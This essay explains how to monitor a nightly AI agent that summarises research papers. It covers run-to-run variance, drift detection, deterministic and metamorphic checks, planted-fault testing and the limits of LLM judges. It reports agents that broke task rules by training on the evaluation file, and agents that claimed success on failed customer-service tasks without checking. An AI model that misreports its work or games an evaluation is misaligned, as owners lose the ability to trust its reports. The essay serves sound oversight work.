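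Multiplying single-run success rates is misleading if failures cluster on particular tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of Yao and colleagues' retail tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight of eight attempts, would have been 2%. The measured value was about 25%, because the agent succeeded reliably on some tasks and rarely on others. Failures of a nightly job can also cluster in time, for example when an archive is down for a week. For the same average success rate, the chance of a perfect month is then higher than the 21% that multiplication gives, but a string of bad nights is also more likely.

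### How many runs a comparison takes

An owner who changes the prompt or the model may need many runs to detect a small improvement. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten identical runs of all 500 tasks, depending on the setup. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

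Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a case closer to that of an owner with a single job. Their agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and were scored on the program's AUROC on flights the agents had never seen. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the averages of the best and worst combinations. When they compared three runs of one combination with three of another, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

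A high score did not guarantee a good run, either. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation.

Averages over a large benchmark can be much steadier than single results. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), two models' overall success rates had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points across three complete runs, and the models kept the same order. This steadiness helps when choosing between models with clearly different scores, but not much when judging whether last night's digest was good.

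### Drift or bad luck

Drift is a lasting change in output quality, and an owner has to distinguish it from ordinary variation. Suppose the owner gives the agent 20 canary tasks, which have known right answers, every night, and a healthy agent passes each with a probability of 95%. A healthy agent passes 19 on average, but it scores 17 or below about 8% of the time. An owner who investigated every score of 17 or below would therefore have a false alarm about every 13 nights.

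A stricter limit reduces false alarms but delays detection of real drift. Another option is to rerun the tasks immediately after a low score. The table compares three rules for a case where drift lowers the pass rate from 95% to 85%.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 17 or less | 13 checks | 1.7 checks |
| Score of 16 or less | 63 checks | 2.8 checks |
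| Score of 17 or less, and again on an immediate rerun | 175 checks | 2.8 checks |

The rerun rule detects the drift as quickly as the stricter limit, with about a third as many false alarms. It adds 20 tasks, but only after a low score. These figures assume that every task is equally likely to fail on every run. If one canary task always fails, it will fail again in the rerun, so the agent's own past scores are a better guide to what is normal than the formula.

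### Control charts and the delay they cost

A control chart, a standard tool of factory quality control, plots a measure over time with a limit that chance alone rarely exceeds. For the share of bad output, the usual upper limit is

$$\bar p + 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the share in a period when the process was healthy and $n$ is the number of outputs behind each point. For the paper agent, $\bar p$ is 5%. A nightly chart with 20 summaries per point has its limit at 3.9 bad summaries, so four or more raise an alarm. A weekly chart with 140 summaries per point has its limit at 14.7, so the alarm comes at fifteen. The next table assumes that the rise in bad summaries begins at the start of a week.

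| | Nightly chart | Weekly chart |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 63 nights | about 220 weeks |
| Average delay if the base rate rises to 10% | 7.5 nights | 16 nights |
| Average delay if the base rate rises to 30% | 1.1 nights | 7 nights |

The longer window almost eliminates false alarms, but it delays detection by at least a week, even when the agent has plainly broken. An owner can keep both charts, taking a quick look after a nightly alarm and investigating properly after a weekly one. Other charts add up small excesses over many points, which helps reveal a slight but lasting drift sooner.

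Both charts need a verdict on every summary, which takes a lot of work. An owner can plot canary scores or the verdicts on a sample instead, but with fewer verdicts per point, small changes take longer to find. A single fault, such as a broken download tool, often spoils several summaries, so real counts vary more than the formula predicts. And if the agent was already poor in the period used to calculate $\bar p$, poor output will look normal on the chart.

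An alarm does not identify its cause. For example, the share of bad summaries may rise because the week's papers were unusually long. Canary tasks can rule out this explanation because their inputs stay the same. A lasting fall in their scores therefore points to the agent, its tools or the provider.

### Two periods of worse answers from Claude

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

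The largest was a routing error. From 5 August, it sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the servers shared their load made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as before, so some users got many poor answers while others noticed nothing.

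The other two bugs appeared in late August. A faulty configuration on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. New code for selecting tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip, and this fault sometimes removed the most probable token from the selection. Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in the small model Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models, but does not say what share of requests either bug affected. The company finished fixing the routing error on its own platform on 16 September, six weeks after it began.

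Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and still completes the test task. Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Complaints surged on 29 August, but Anthropic did not at first connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

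The routing error would have been hard for the owner to find too. If every misrouted request had ruined a summary, the first stage would have raised the paper agent's base rate from 5% to 5.8%, or about one more bad summary a week. Neither control chart could reliably detect that. A lasting misrouting rate of 16% would have raised the base rate to about 20%, or 28 bad summaries a week, and the weekly chart would almost certainly have shown it. Anthropic said it would introduce more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the live systems.

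In spring 2026, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It had found that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. It reversed the decision on 7 April.
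- On 26 March, it introduced a change to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

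The instruction on length had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, but only after Anthropic ran a broader set. If that meant a fall from 95% to 92% on the 20 canary tasks, the share of checks scoring 17 or less would have risen from 8% to 21%, and most checks would still have looked normal. Anthropic again found the early complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and at first it did not reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations.

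These changes did not affect customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API. A nightly job in Claude Code could have run with the lower effort setting and the length limit. The memory bug would not have affected it if, like the paper agent, it started a new session each night and never sat idle for an hour. Both accounts come from the company responsible for the faults, so there is no independent check on the figures, but they do show that an agent's output can get worse while its owner changes nothing.

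### Accurate output that becomes too narrow

The share of bad outputs can stay constant while the output as a whole becomes less useful. If all twenty papers in the digest came from one small subfield, each summary could be accurate, but the reader would miss everything else.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, supports this concern with what she calls empirical data from another study, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while output diversity fell 6.5-fold. The figures come from a simulation in Pandey (2026), *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*. Pandey generated five artificial weeks of 100 outputs each, drawn from 20 categories in the first two weeks, 8 in the next two and 3 in the last. He set the accuracy at 0.86 to 0.88 himself, so its stability was an assumption rather than a finding.

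Pandey's diversity score is the number of different categories divided by the number of outputs. It falls from 20/100 to 3/100, a factor of 6.7, slightly more than the 6.5 in the text. Pandey states that the experiments contain no production data. He describes a real recommendation system that became repetitive while its accuracy measures looked good, but gives no diversity figures for it. He says the problem went unnoticed for one to two weeks. Bajaj discloses that Pandey also served as the independent annotator for her study.

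The simulation shows that an accuracy score does not measure variety. It also shows that a measure of variety can mislead. Pandey's second measure, entropy, is high when outputs are spread evenly over the categories. It was 0.965 in the first week, with 20 categories, and 0.973 in the fourth, with only 8 left. These values are consistent with a calculation that counts only the categories still present each week. Measured against all 20 original categories, entropy would be about 0.68 in the fourth week and about 0.32 in the last.

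The owner of the paper agent could count how many of the reader's topics appear in each week's 140 summaries. A low count in one week may only reflect what researchers published, so the owner needs to compare it with the normal range, as with the share of bad summaries.

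## What can be checked without judging quality

Charting bad summaries on a control chart requires judging whether every summary is good or bad, and so does calculating precision and recall. Software testers call a procedure for making such judgments a test oracle. Many programs have no test oracle, which is known as the oracle problem.

Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, called a program non-testable if it has no oracle or if working out the correct output is too hard in practice. Her examples include programs written to find an unknown answer and programs that produce more output than anyone can check. The paper agent has both problems. Its reader can't know what a correct summary would contain without reading the papers, and reading twenty papers a night would defeat the agent's purpose.

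*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes four ways to decide whether a program behaved correctly. A formal specification may define the correct behaviour. If there is none, testers may be able to use something related, such as an earlier version of the program. Some events, such as a crash, are faults in almost any program, so checking for them requires no knowledge of the task. When none of these is enough, a person has to judge.

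The owner can write deterministic checks even though nobody has a formal specification of a good summary. These checks are rules in ordinary code that always return the same result for the same output, and each tests one property that a good digest must have.

### Why a stored answer does not work for free text

A tester can check a program that adds up invoices by storing the correct total and comparing the program's answer with it. But writing a reference answer for each of the week's 140 summaries would take more work than the agent saves. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) likewise notes that tests of LLM software in general may need millions of inputs, and people can rarely label that many.

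Even with a stored summary, the comparison would be difficult. Suppose a paper gives error rates of 12% for method A and 9% for method B. "B makes fewer errors than A" and "A is less accurate than B" are both correct, but if either were the stored summary, an exact comparison would reject the other. Counting shared words is worse, because the false sentence "A makes fewer errors than B" contains exactly the same words as the first correct one.

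Software that scores similarity of meaning makes mistakes too. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) used a small language model to score similarity and counted two answers as equivalent if their score was above a threshold. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms they examined occurred because the software failed to match "unknown" with a similar reply that meant the same thing. In another task, the model being tested had to name the relation between Charles I and Charles II. "Son" and "successor" are both valid, but a test with one stored label accepts only one.

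Stored answers also go out of date. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) point out in *When Knowledge Changes* that the right answer to a fixed question can change whenever somebody updates the documents behind it. For example, the answer to "Which method has the lowest error rate on this benchmark?" may change after the next night's papers.

Comparing outputs works much better when the answer comes from a short list. When Cho and colleagues asked models whether one sentence followed from another, with three permitted answers, comparing the outputs caused no false alarms. The owner of the paper agent can similarly ask for a few fixed fields beside each summary, such as the number of participants and which method did better. Ordinary code can then compare those fields exactly, although the prose remains unchecked.

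### Format, links and quotations

The simplest rules check format and count. The file must contain twenty entries, each with a title, a link and a summary of reasonable length, and no paper may appear twice. These rules catch a digest that breaks off after the twelfth paper, or a title field that contains a separator. A rule can also search for text that should never appear. In Wu's system, searching the stored signals for "HTTP Error 400" would have stopped the invented Hugging Face crisis before the final LLM call.

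A program can check links by requesting each address and reading the status code. Some sites return a success code with a "not found" page, so the program should also compare the title on the page with the title in the digest. This catches dead links, invented links and links to the wrong paper, but a correct link proves only that the paper exists.

The owner can prompt the agent to quote one exact sentence from the paper in each summary, which lets a program link the summary to the paper's text. The program downloads its own copy of the paper, converts it to plain text and searches for the sentence. It has to standardize line breaks, hyphens and quotation marks before searching, or it will reject exact quotations. It should also require a minimum length, because three common words in a row will turn up in almost any paper.

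The search catches quotations that are invented or come from a different paper, but it misses exact quotations that mislead out of context. Authors often state a view to reject it, and quoting that sentence alone gives the reader the opposite of the paper's position.

The owner might add a rule that every number in a summary must appear in the paper. This would catch many invented figures, but also reject a summary that correctly describes a fall in error rate from 12% to 9% as "25% fewer errors". Because good summaries can break such a rule, a violation is a reason to review the summary rather than discard it.

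### Comparing claims with the actual state

An agent's text often describes its own actions, and many of those actions leave records outside the text. Barr and colleagues note that a tester can observe a database's contents as well as a program's direct output. Yao and colleagues' customer service benchmark relies partly on checking database contents. Unlike their simulated shop, a scheduled agent rarely has a single correct final state, but its owner can usually name some conditions that the final state must meet.

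A checking program can test the claim "20 papers read" by counting the downloads in the log, but to catch partial downloads it also needs to compare each file's size with the size of the original. To test the claim that the email went out, the program can look in the reader's inbox for last night's message. If the agent updates a website or a database, the program can open the public page or query the record.

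The evidence has to come from a source the agent doesn't write to. If the agent keeps the download log itself, a false claim in the digest may match a false entry in the log.

Wu applies the same method to the schedule. A program compares the list of jobs that should exist with cron's actual timetable, which reveals a job that nobody added. Wu's experience also shows how such comparisons go wrong:

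- One helper program compared line counts with "less than" where it needed "equal to", and it reported success for a timetable change that the system had rejected.
- The diagnostic tools in the 60-day backup case now record "denied" separately from an empty result. An inbox check likewise needs three verdicts: found, not found and unable to look.
- The program that compared the schedules also corrected any differences, and a bug made it create duplicate timetable entries on three occasions. The operators then restricted the audit to reporting.

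State comparison is the best of these checks for catching false success, but it doesn't test the content.

### Canary tasks

For the paper agent, a canary task could be a stored paper with a few facts that the summary must get right, such as that the study had twelve participants and found no significant effect. The agent should receive it with the same prompt, model and tools as the night's real papers, because otherwise the canary doesn't test the system that summarizes them. If the agent enters these facts in fixed fields, code can check them.

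Published papers make poor canaries because the model may have seen them in training. Cho and colleagues suspected that their models had seen well-known test questions in training, because the models sometimes answered badly garbled versions surprisingly well. An unpublished or invented paper avoids this problem.

Canaries catch faults that affect many outputs, such as a broken file converter or a worse model version, but miss faults that depend on the night's papers. A canary with stored input always has the same right answer, but it skips the live search, so it can't detect that an archive has stopped applying the date filter. A canary that runs a live search would test the filter, but its right answer changes as new papers appear. Comparing the dates of the returned papers with the filter detects this fault without a canary.

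A perfect canary score therefore says something about the agent's general condition and nothing about whether its summary of the seventh paper is right.

### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test runs a program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Barr and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(x) = e^x$. A tester may not know the value of $e^{0.3}$, but does know that

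$$e^{0.3} \times e^{-0.3} = 1$$

If the program's two results don't multiply to 1, allowing for rounding, at least one of them is wrong. The tester doesn't need to know the correct value of either.

For text, the tester changes a document in a known way and states in advance what should happen to the output. The table adapts relations from recent research to the paper agent.

| Change to a copy of the paper | What should happen to the summary |
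|---|---|
| Raise the number of participants from 12 to 1,200 | It gives the new number |
| Delete the results section | It states that the results are missing |
| Add a paragraph on an unrelated subject | It keeps the same content |
| Insert a sentence that contradicts the main result | It mentions the contradiction |
| Supply the text as a web page instead of a PDF | It keeps the same content |

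If the summary still gives 12 participants after the first change, that number must have come from something other than the supplied text, such as the model's memory or a stored copy. Deleting the results section tests whether the model makes up results when they are missing, as can happen after a partial download.

The first four changes follow Kim and colleagues, who tested question-answering systems that search a document collection and give the passages they find to an LLM. They made 11 kinds of change and ran over 28,000 altered cases. Depending on the dataset, 4.9% to 10.2% of the cases violated the expected relation. They made some changes to the collection before the search and others only to the passages the search had found. The two approaches exposed largely different faults, with an overlap of 12% to 45%. An owner who edits only the downloaded text would therefore miss faults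 that appear when the agent has to find the edited paper through its search.

The last change in the table follows *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested four LLM document services on the same content in four file formats. On average, the decision depended on the format in 41% of cases. In one example, a model comparing two patients' records correctly gave them equal priority from a plain text file, but from a CSV table it gave one patient high priority and cited the patients' jobs. Decisions also varied between repeated runs, so chance may account for part of the 41%. Format clearly had an effect too, since in the worst case changing it cut accuracy by more than 50%.

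The evidence the model cited differed substantially between formats in about 25% of cases. In over a third of those, the decision stayed the same, so comparing only the final decisions would have missed the change.

### How reliable metamorphic tests are

Cho and colleagues provide the broadest test of the method. They collected 191 relations from earlier research, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 561,000 tests on three models. On average, 18% of the tests found a violation, and rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

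Many violations were false alarms. The researchers examined 967 by hand and judged only 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was changing the input too much or too little. In one case, an automatically generated spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", so the model could hardly be expected to give the same answer.

Because the datasets came with correct answers, Cho and colleagues could also count what the tests missed:

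| | Original output correct | Original output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | about 53% of tests | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

The original output was wrong in about 37 of every 100 tests, but the relation was violated in only 10 of those 37. When a test passed, the original output was still wrong about a third of the time. Cho and colleagues explain that a model that gets the original wrong often gets the changed version wrong in the same way, so the two outputs agree. The 11% in the table are not all false alarms, because the answer to the changed input may be the wrong one.

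Kim and colleagues report much better results. They compared their tests' verdicts with ground truth using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in a number from 0 to 1. Their tests scored 0.93 to 1.00, while the best measure from RAGAS, a toolkit that uses LLMs to score systems that answer from documents, reached 0.57. The two studies differ too much to show which result an owner should expect. Cho and colleagues used older models and many general-purpose changes, such as typing errors and synonyms, while Kim and colleagues designed their changes for systems that answer from documents. Neither study tested summaries, although Cho and colleagues list 17 relations proposed for them.

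Random variation makes a single violation hard to interpret. Cho and colleagues repeated about 99,000 failed tests, for ten runs in total per test. 28% failed every time, and 62% failed at least six times. Barr and colleagues describe statistical metamorphic testing for programs whose output varies, which compares the results of many runs instead of one pair. The owner could have the agent summarise both versions of a paper five times each and compare how often each fixed field has the expected value. That takes ten extra summaries for one relation on one paper, so it suits a weekly test better than a nightly one.

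### One night through the checks

Suppose the agent finishes a digest at 02:40 and, as on an average night, one of its twenty summaries is bad. The agent misread the error rates in the paper on methods A and B as scores where higher is better. Its summary therefore concludes that A outperforms B and supports this with an exact quotation: "Method A reached 12% and method B 9%."

1. **Format and count.** The file contains twenty entries of the right length, with all fields filled in. It passes.
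2. **Links.** All twenty pages open and their titles match. They pass.
3. **Quotations.** The program finds every quotation in its own copy of the paper, including the one about A and B. They pass.
4. **Actual state.** The log shows twenty complete downloads, and the digest is in the reader's inbox. Both claims pass.
5. **Canary tasks.** The agent gets 19 of 20 right, the average for a healthy agent. This raises no alarm.
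6. **Metamorphic test.** The program exchanges the two figures in a copy of the paper, so that A has 9% and B has 12%. The agent makes the same mistake again and concludes that B outperforms A. The conclusion has changed with the figures, as the relation requires, so the test passes.

The reader receives a reversed conclusion with a working link and a real quotation, and the quotation may make the summary more convincing. If the owner had thought to include a canary paper with a table of error rates, it could have exposed the agent's habit, but it would not have identified this summary as wrong.

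With a different fault in the same summary, the night could have ended differently:

| Fault in the one bad summary | First check to fail |
|---|---|
| The summary is missing | Format and count |
| The link leads to another paper | Links |
| The agent invented the quotation | Quotations |
| The agent saw only the first pages of the paper | Actual state, through the file size |
| The summary omits that the study had twelve participants | None, unless a fixed field requires the number |
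| The paper doesn't interest the reader | None |
| The conclusion is reversed | None |

The checks work for faults that leave a difference between two things a program can compare exactly. A reversed conclusion leaves no such difference.

### Planting faults to test the checks

A check that always passes looks the same as a check on an agent that never fails. Wu's 67 empty checks each had a short piece of code in a configuration file, but in a field with a different name from the one the program running the checks looked for. The program found no code and ran an empty string instead. This raised no error, so all 67 checks passed every time for months.

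Wu's operators found the fault when they added a new rule and deliberately broke what it was supposed to protect, and the check still passed. In this procedure, which Wu calls sabotage validation, operators introduce a fault, confirm that the check fails, and then undo the fault. Sabotage validation also exposed checks that searched files for a forbidden phrase and found it in their own code.

The owner of the paper agent can test these checks on copies of an old digest and the download log. Deleting one summary should make the count fail, changing one word in a quotation should make the quotation search fail, and removing a line from the log should make the state comparison fail. The owner then restores the copies and runs the checks again to confirm that they pass, since a check that always fails can't distinguish a good digest from a bad one.

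The planted fault has to go through the whole system that runs at night. In Wu's case, the code in the 67 checks may have been sound. A test that called that code directly would have missed the fault, which was in the program meant to run it. The alarm needs testing too. Another of Wu's programs counted checks with the result "fail" but not those that had crashed with the result "error", so it reported that every rule held while some of the checks were not working.

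Planting faults tests only for the faults people think of. Wu's operators once planted 16 in the live project, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected weak points. The checks caught all 16, but only after the operators had added more checks in response to the first attempt.

### How much a pass is worth

Barr and colleagues define two properties that state exactly what a set of checks can prove. Let $D$ mean that the checks accept an output and $G$ that the output is in fact right. The checks are complete if they accept every right output, and sound if every output they accept is right:

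$$\text{complete: } G \Rightarrow D \qquad\qquad \text{sound: } D \Rightarrow G$$

If the checks are complete, meaning that every good output passes them, any output they reject must be bad. An owner can come close to this by using only rules that every good summary satisfies and by testing that the code applies them correctly. For example, a summary with an invented quotation is bad, however good the rest of it may be. The same checks are not sound, because bad summaries can also pass them, so passing cannot certify a summary as good.

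A summary that passes the checks can still be somewhat more likely to be good. Suppose the checks reject three of the week's seven bad summaries and none of the 133 good ones. Their precision is 100% and their recall is 43%. Of the 137 summaries that pass, four are bad, which is 2.9%, compared with 5% before the checks. If all seven bad summaries were misreadings like the one about methods A and B, the checks would reject none of them, and the rate would stay at 5%.

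## How well LLM judges recognise failed runs

The deterministic checks accepted the reversed summary of methods A and B because their code has no rule that a lower error rate is better. An LLM judge given both the paper and the summary may detect the reversal and reject the conclusion. It follows instructions written in ordinary language and usually answers in one of three forms.

| Form | Possible instruction for the paper agent | What it suits |
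|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Does the paper contradict any claim in this summary? | Flagging summaries for review |
| Score | Rate the accuracy of this summary from 1 to 10 | Ranking the week's 140 summaries so that a person can start with the worst |
| Comparison | Which of these two summaries of the paper is more accurate? | Choosing between two prompts or models |

The agent writes only one summary of each paper, so the judge can't check last night's digest by comparing two versions. With any of the forms, the owner can give the judge a reference, such as a list of facts that the summary must contain.

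Unlike an exact comparison, an LLM judge can accept two correct summaries that use different words. It can also give a reason for each verdict, and checking twenty summaries a night takes only twenty model calls. The accuracy of its verdicts depends heavily on what researchers ask it to do.

### Agreement on which answer is better

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) popularised the use of LLMs as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They collected answers to 80 two-part questions from six chatbots and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. GPT-4, then a leading model, made the same comparisons. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, and two human judges agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

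These results are dated, since GPT-4 has had several generations of successors. They also measured how often the judge agreed with voters about which of two answers was better, not whether it could detect failed runs. If two summaries both reverse a paper's conclusion but one is clearer, a judge that picks the clearer one will agree with the voters. Agreement approached 100% when one chatbot was much better than the other, but was about 70% for closely matched pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

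Even agreement with the ground truth can be a poor measure of a judge when failures are rare. A judge that passed all 140 of the paper agent's weekly summaries would agree with the ground truth on 133 of them, or 95%, but would miss all seven bad ones.

Zheng and colleagues ran one small test of error detection. GPT-4 judged answers to ten maths questions, with each question's answers shown in two orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 cases. It did so even on questions it could solve by itself. When GPT-4 first solved each question and was then given its own solution as a reference, the number fell to 3 of 20.

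### Ranking long answers with experts

A more recent test is closer to the paper agent's work, because it concerns long texts without a single right answer. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had 47 business experts write 413 questions from cases they knew, each with a checklist of points a good answer should cover. Six LLMs answered every question. Two experts graded each answer with the checklist and a five-part rubric, and ranked the six answers to each question. Grading the answers to one question took an expert about five hours, which shows why people want an automatic judge.

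The researchers gave the same three tasks to one LLM, DeepSeek v4-Pro, and compared rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of answer pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones. The judge's τ with an individual expert was 0.47 to 0.51, depending on the grading method, while two experts' τ with each other was 0.34 to 0.43. Six answers form 15 pairs, so in the direct rankings the judge and an expert put about 11 pairs in the same order, compared with about 10 for two experts.

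The judge's correlation may be higher because each expert's grades contain some personal taste and some mistakes, which averaging reduces. The judge's τ with the average of the two experts was higher, at 0.54 to 0.55. Arnal and colleagues call the higher correlation an artifact of the judge's more extreme scores, but that is doubtful because τ depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scores doesn't change.

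The study's data do show a problem for an owner who wants to set a pass mark. On the rubric's scale of 1 to 5, the best model averaged 4.54 from the judge and 4.14 from the experts. The worst model averaged 2.72 from the judge and 3.04 from the experts, so with a pass mark of 3 its average would pass with the experts and fail with the judge. The judge also found fewer checklist points than the experts did in the answers of all six models. It may therefore be good at putting the worst summaries at the top of a review list but still give a misleading count of the bad ones. The study tested only one judge and gave it an expert's checklist for every question, which the owner of the paper agent doesn't have.

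### Judges of phone, desktop and web agents

Several studies test more directly whether a judge can tell a failed run from a successful one. Judges did best on runs by phone agents. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs, of which people labelled 47% as failures. They tried six judging methods, each with five LLMs, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Their own simple method, which shows the judge the task, the actions and a sample of screenshots, was the best with three of the five LLMs. For comparison, two human annotators agreed on 88% of runs before they discussed their differences.

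Phone screenshots often show directly whether the task succeeded, for example when a new alarm appears in the clock app, but a summary of a paper has no visual equivalent. The balanced set also makes the judge look more useful than it would be for an agent that rarely fails. If a judge correctly classified 91% of bad summaries and 91% of good ones, in a week it would flag about six of the paper agent's seven bad summaries but also twelve good ones, so two in three flags would be false alarms.

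An accuracy score also doesn't show which kind of error a judge tends to make. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that nearly all methods got wrong and found that one LLM tended to reject successful runs while another tended to accept failed ones. The second tendency is a much bigger problem for an owner looking for silent failures.

A program that can read the result directly does better than an LLM judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 runs of agents that operate a desktop computer. A hard-coded check of the application's state matched the human verdict on 113 runs (94%), while an LLM judge matched it on 95 (79%). For instance, the judge could see only part of a terminal window and had to infer the rest.

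Some faults are much easier to recognise than others. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 expert-labelled runs of web agents, giving them the agent's steps and the text of the final page. The judges found needless repetition reliably, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%. For unintended side effects, such as changing a setting that the user never mentioned, the LLM judges scored only 27% to 34%.

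Part of that gap arises because side effects were rare, occurring in only 19 runs. The hypothetical check from the first section, with a recall of 71% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, has an F1 score of 32% at the paper agent's base rate. A check that is moderately good at telling faulty runs from sound ones can therefore have a low F1 score when faults are rare.

### Recall for faults the judge cannot see

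*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how recall can mislead in the other direction. The experiment uses a simulated support desk where a script handles each request correctly, so the right procedure is known exactly. A program then plants a single fault in a copy of a correct run, such as refunding the right amount without the required eligibility check. The test set contains 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones.

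The first judge, an open model with 14 billion parameters, received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six types of fault leave the reply unchanged, so the judge couldn't detect them. Its recall on those types was still 34% to 76%. It flagged the clean originals of those runs equally often, which means it was reacting to the kind of request and not to the fault. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies, which gives zero for these four types.

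The same model did far better when it was given every step and told to check each one. It flagged 86% of all faulty runs, including every fault of the four hidden types, and none of the 100 clean runs. With the same instruction, an open model with 8 billion parameters wrongly flagged all 100 clean runs.

A hundred clean runs are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. The true rate could be as high as 3.6%. In that case, if 5% of runs were faulty, precision (the share of flagged runs that are actually faulty) could be as low as 55%. For the judge that saw only the reply, precision would be about 9%.

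One type of fault added an invented promise to the reply. The program used four different sentences for this, and the step-checking judge flagged one of them every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. The judge compared the agent's actions with the written procedure much more reliably than it compared the agent's text with the facts. This weakness matters for a digest because many of the serious faults in the paper agent's output are in the text.

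All of these faults came from a program that altered a six-step script. Real agents produce longer and messier runs, and their faults may be less obvious.

### False success in 9,876 customer service runs

Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tests judges on the failures of real agents, especially false successes. Its main data are 9,876 public runs on τ²-bench, the successor to Yao and colleagues' customer service benchmark. Like the original, τ²-bench scores a run by the final state of the database. The agents came from eight model families and handled requests to an airline, a shop and a telecom company.

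To find false successes among the 1,730 failed runs, Advani searched each agent's closing message for phrases that indicate completion, such as "successfully" or "you're all set", and phrases that indicate failure or a handoff, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". Advani labelled runs with only completion phrases as false successes (616), runs with only failure or handoff phrases as honest failures (753), and the rest as ambiguous (361). A person read a sample of 200 runs from the first two groups in full and agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

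The second source is AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated email, payment and music apps. Each agent ends its run by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so the labels don't depend on how an agent words its message. Advani left out agent designs that always write "success" and used 1,879 failed runs from two others.

| Domain | Failed runs | Share of failures that are false successes |
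|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% |

Across the three customer service domains, 616 of 9,876 runs (about 6%) were false successes, close to the paper agent's 5% rate of bad summaries. In telecom, the simulated customer can also inspect and change the state of the device, which may reduce false claims. Advani rightly treats this as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain and 15 cases. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model often reasoned that its action must have worked instead of checking.

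A true closing message can be labelled a false success, because the phrase search doesn't compare the agent's claim with the database. It establishes only that the agent claimed to have completed something and that the run failed. For example, an agent that issued a refund but didn't change the customer's address, as it was supposed to, would count as a false success even if it truthfully reported only the refund.

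### Five judges, none above 0.65

Advani gave five LLMs a sample of runs with about 95 false successes and 105 true ones, and had them state whether the agent completed the task and how confident they were. Each judge worked with five versions of the prompt:

- the full run;
- the run without the agent's closing message;
- the full run with five criteria to verify first;
- only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results;
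- the full run with an instruction to go through it turn by turn.

Three of the judges also received the benchmark's description of the task, including the correct actions, which the agents never saw. The table gives the AUROC for telling false successes from true ones.

| Judge | Lowest to highest over five prompts | With the correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576–0.640 | 0.632 |
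| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.517–0.573 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478–0.554 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.458–0.545 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.479–0.538 | 0.528 |

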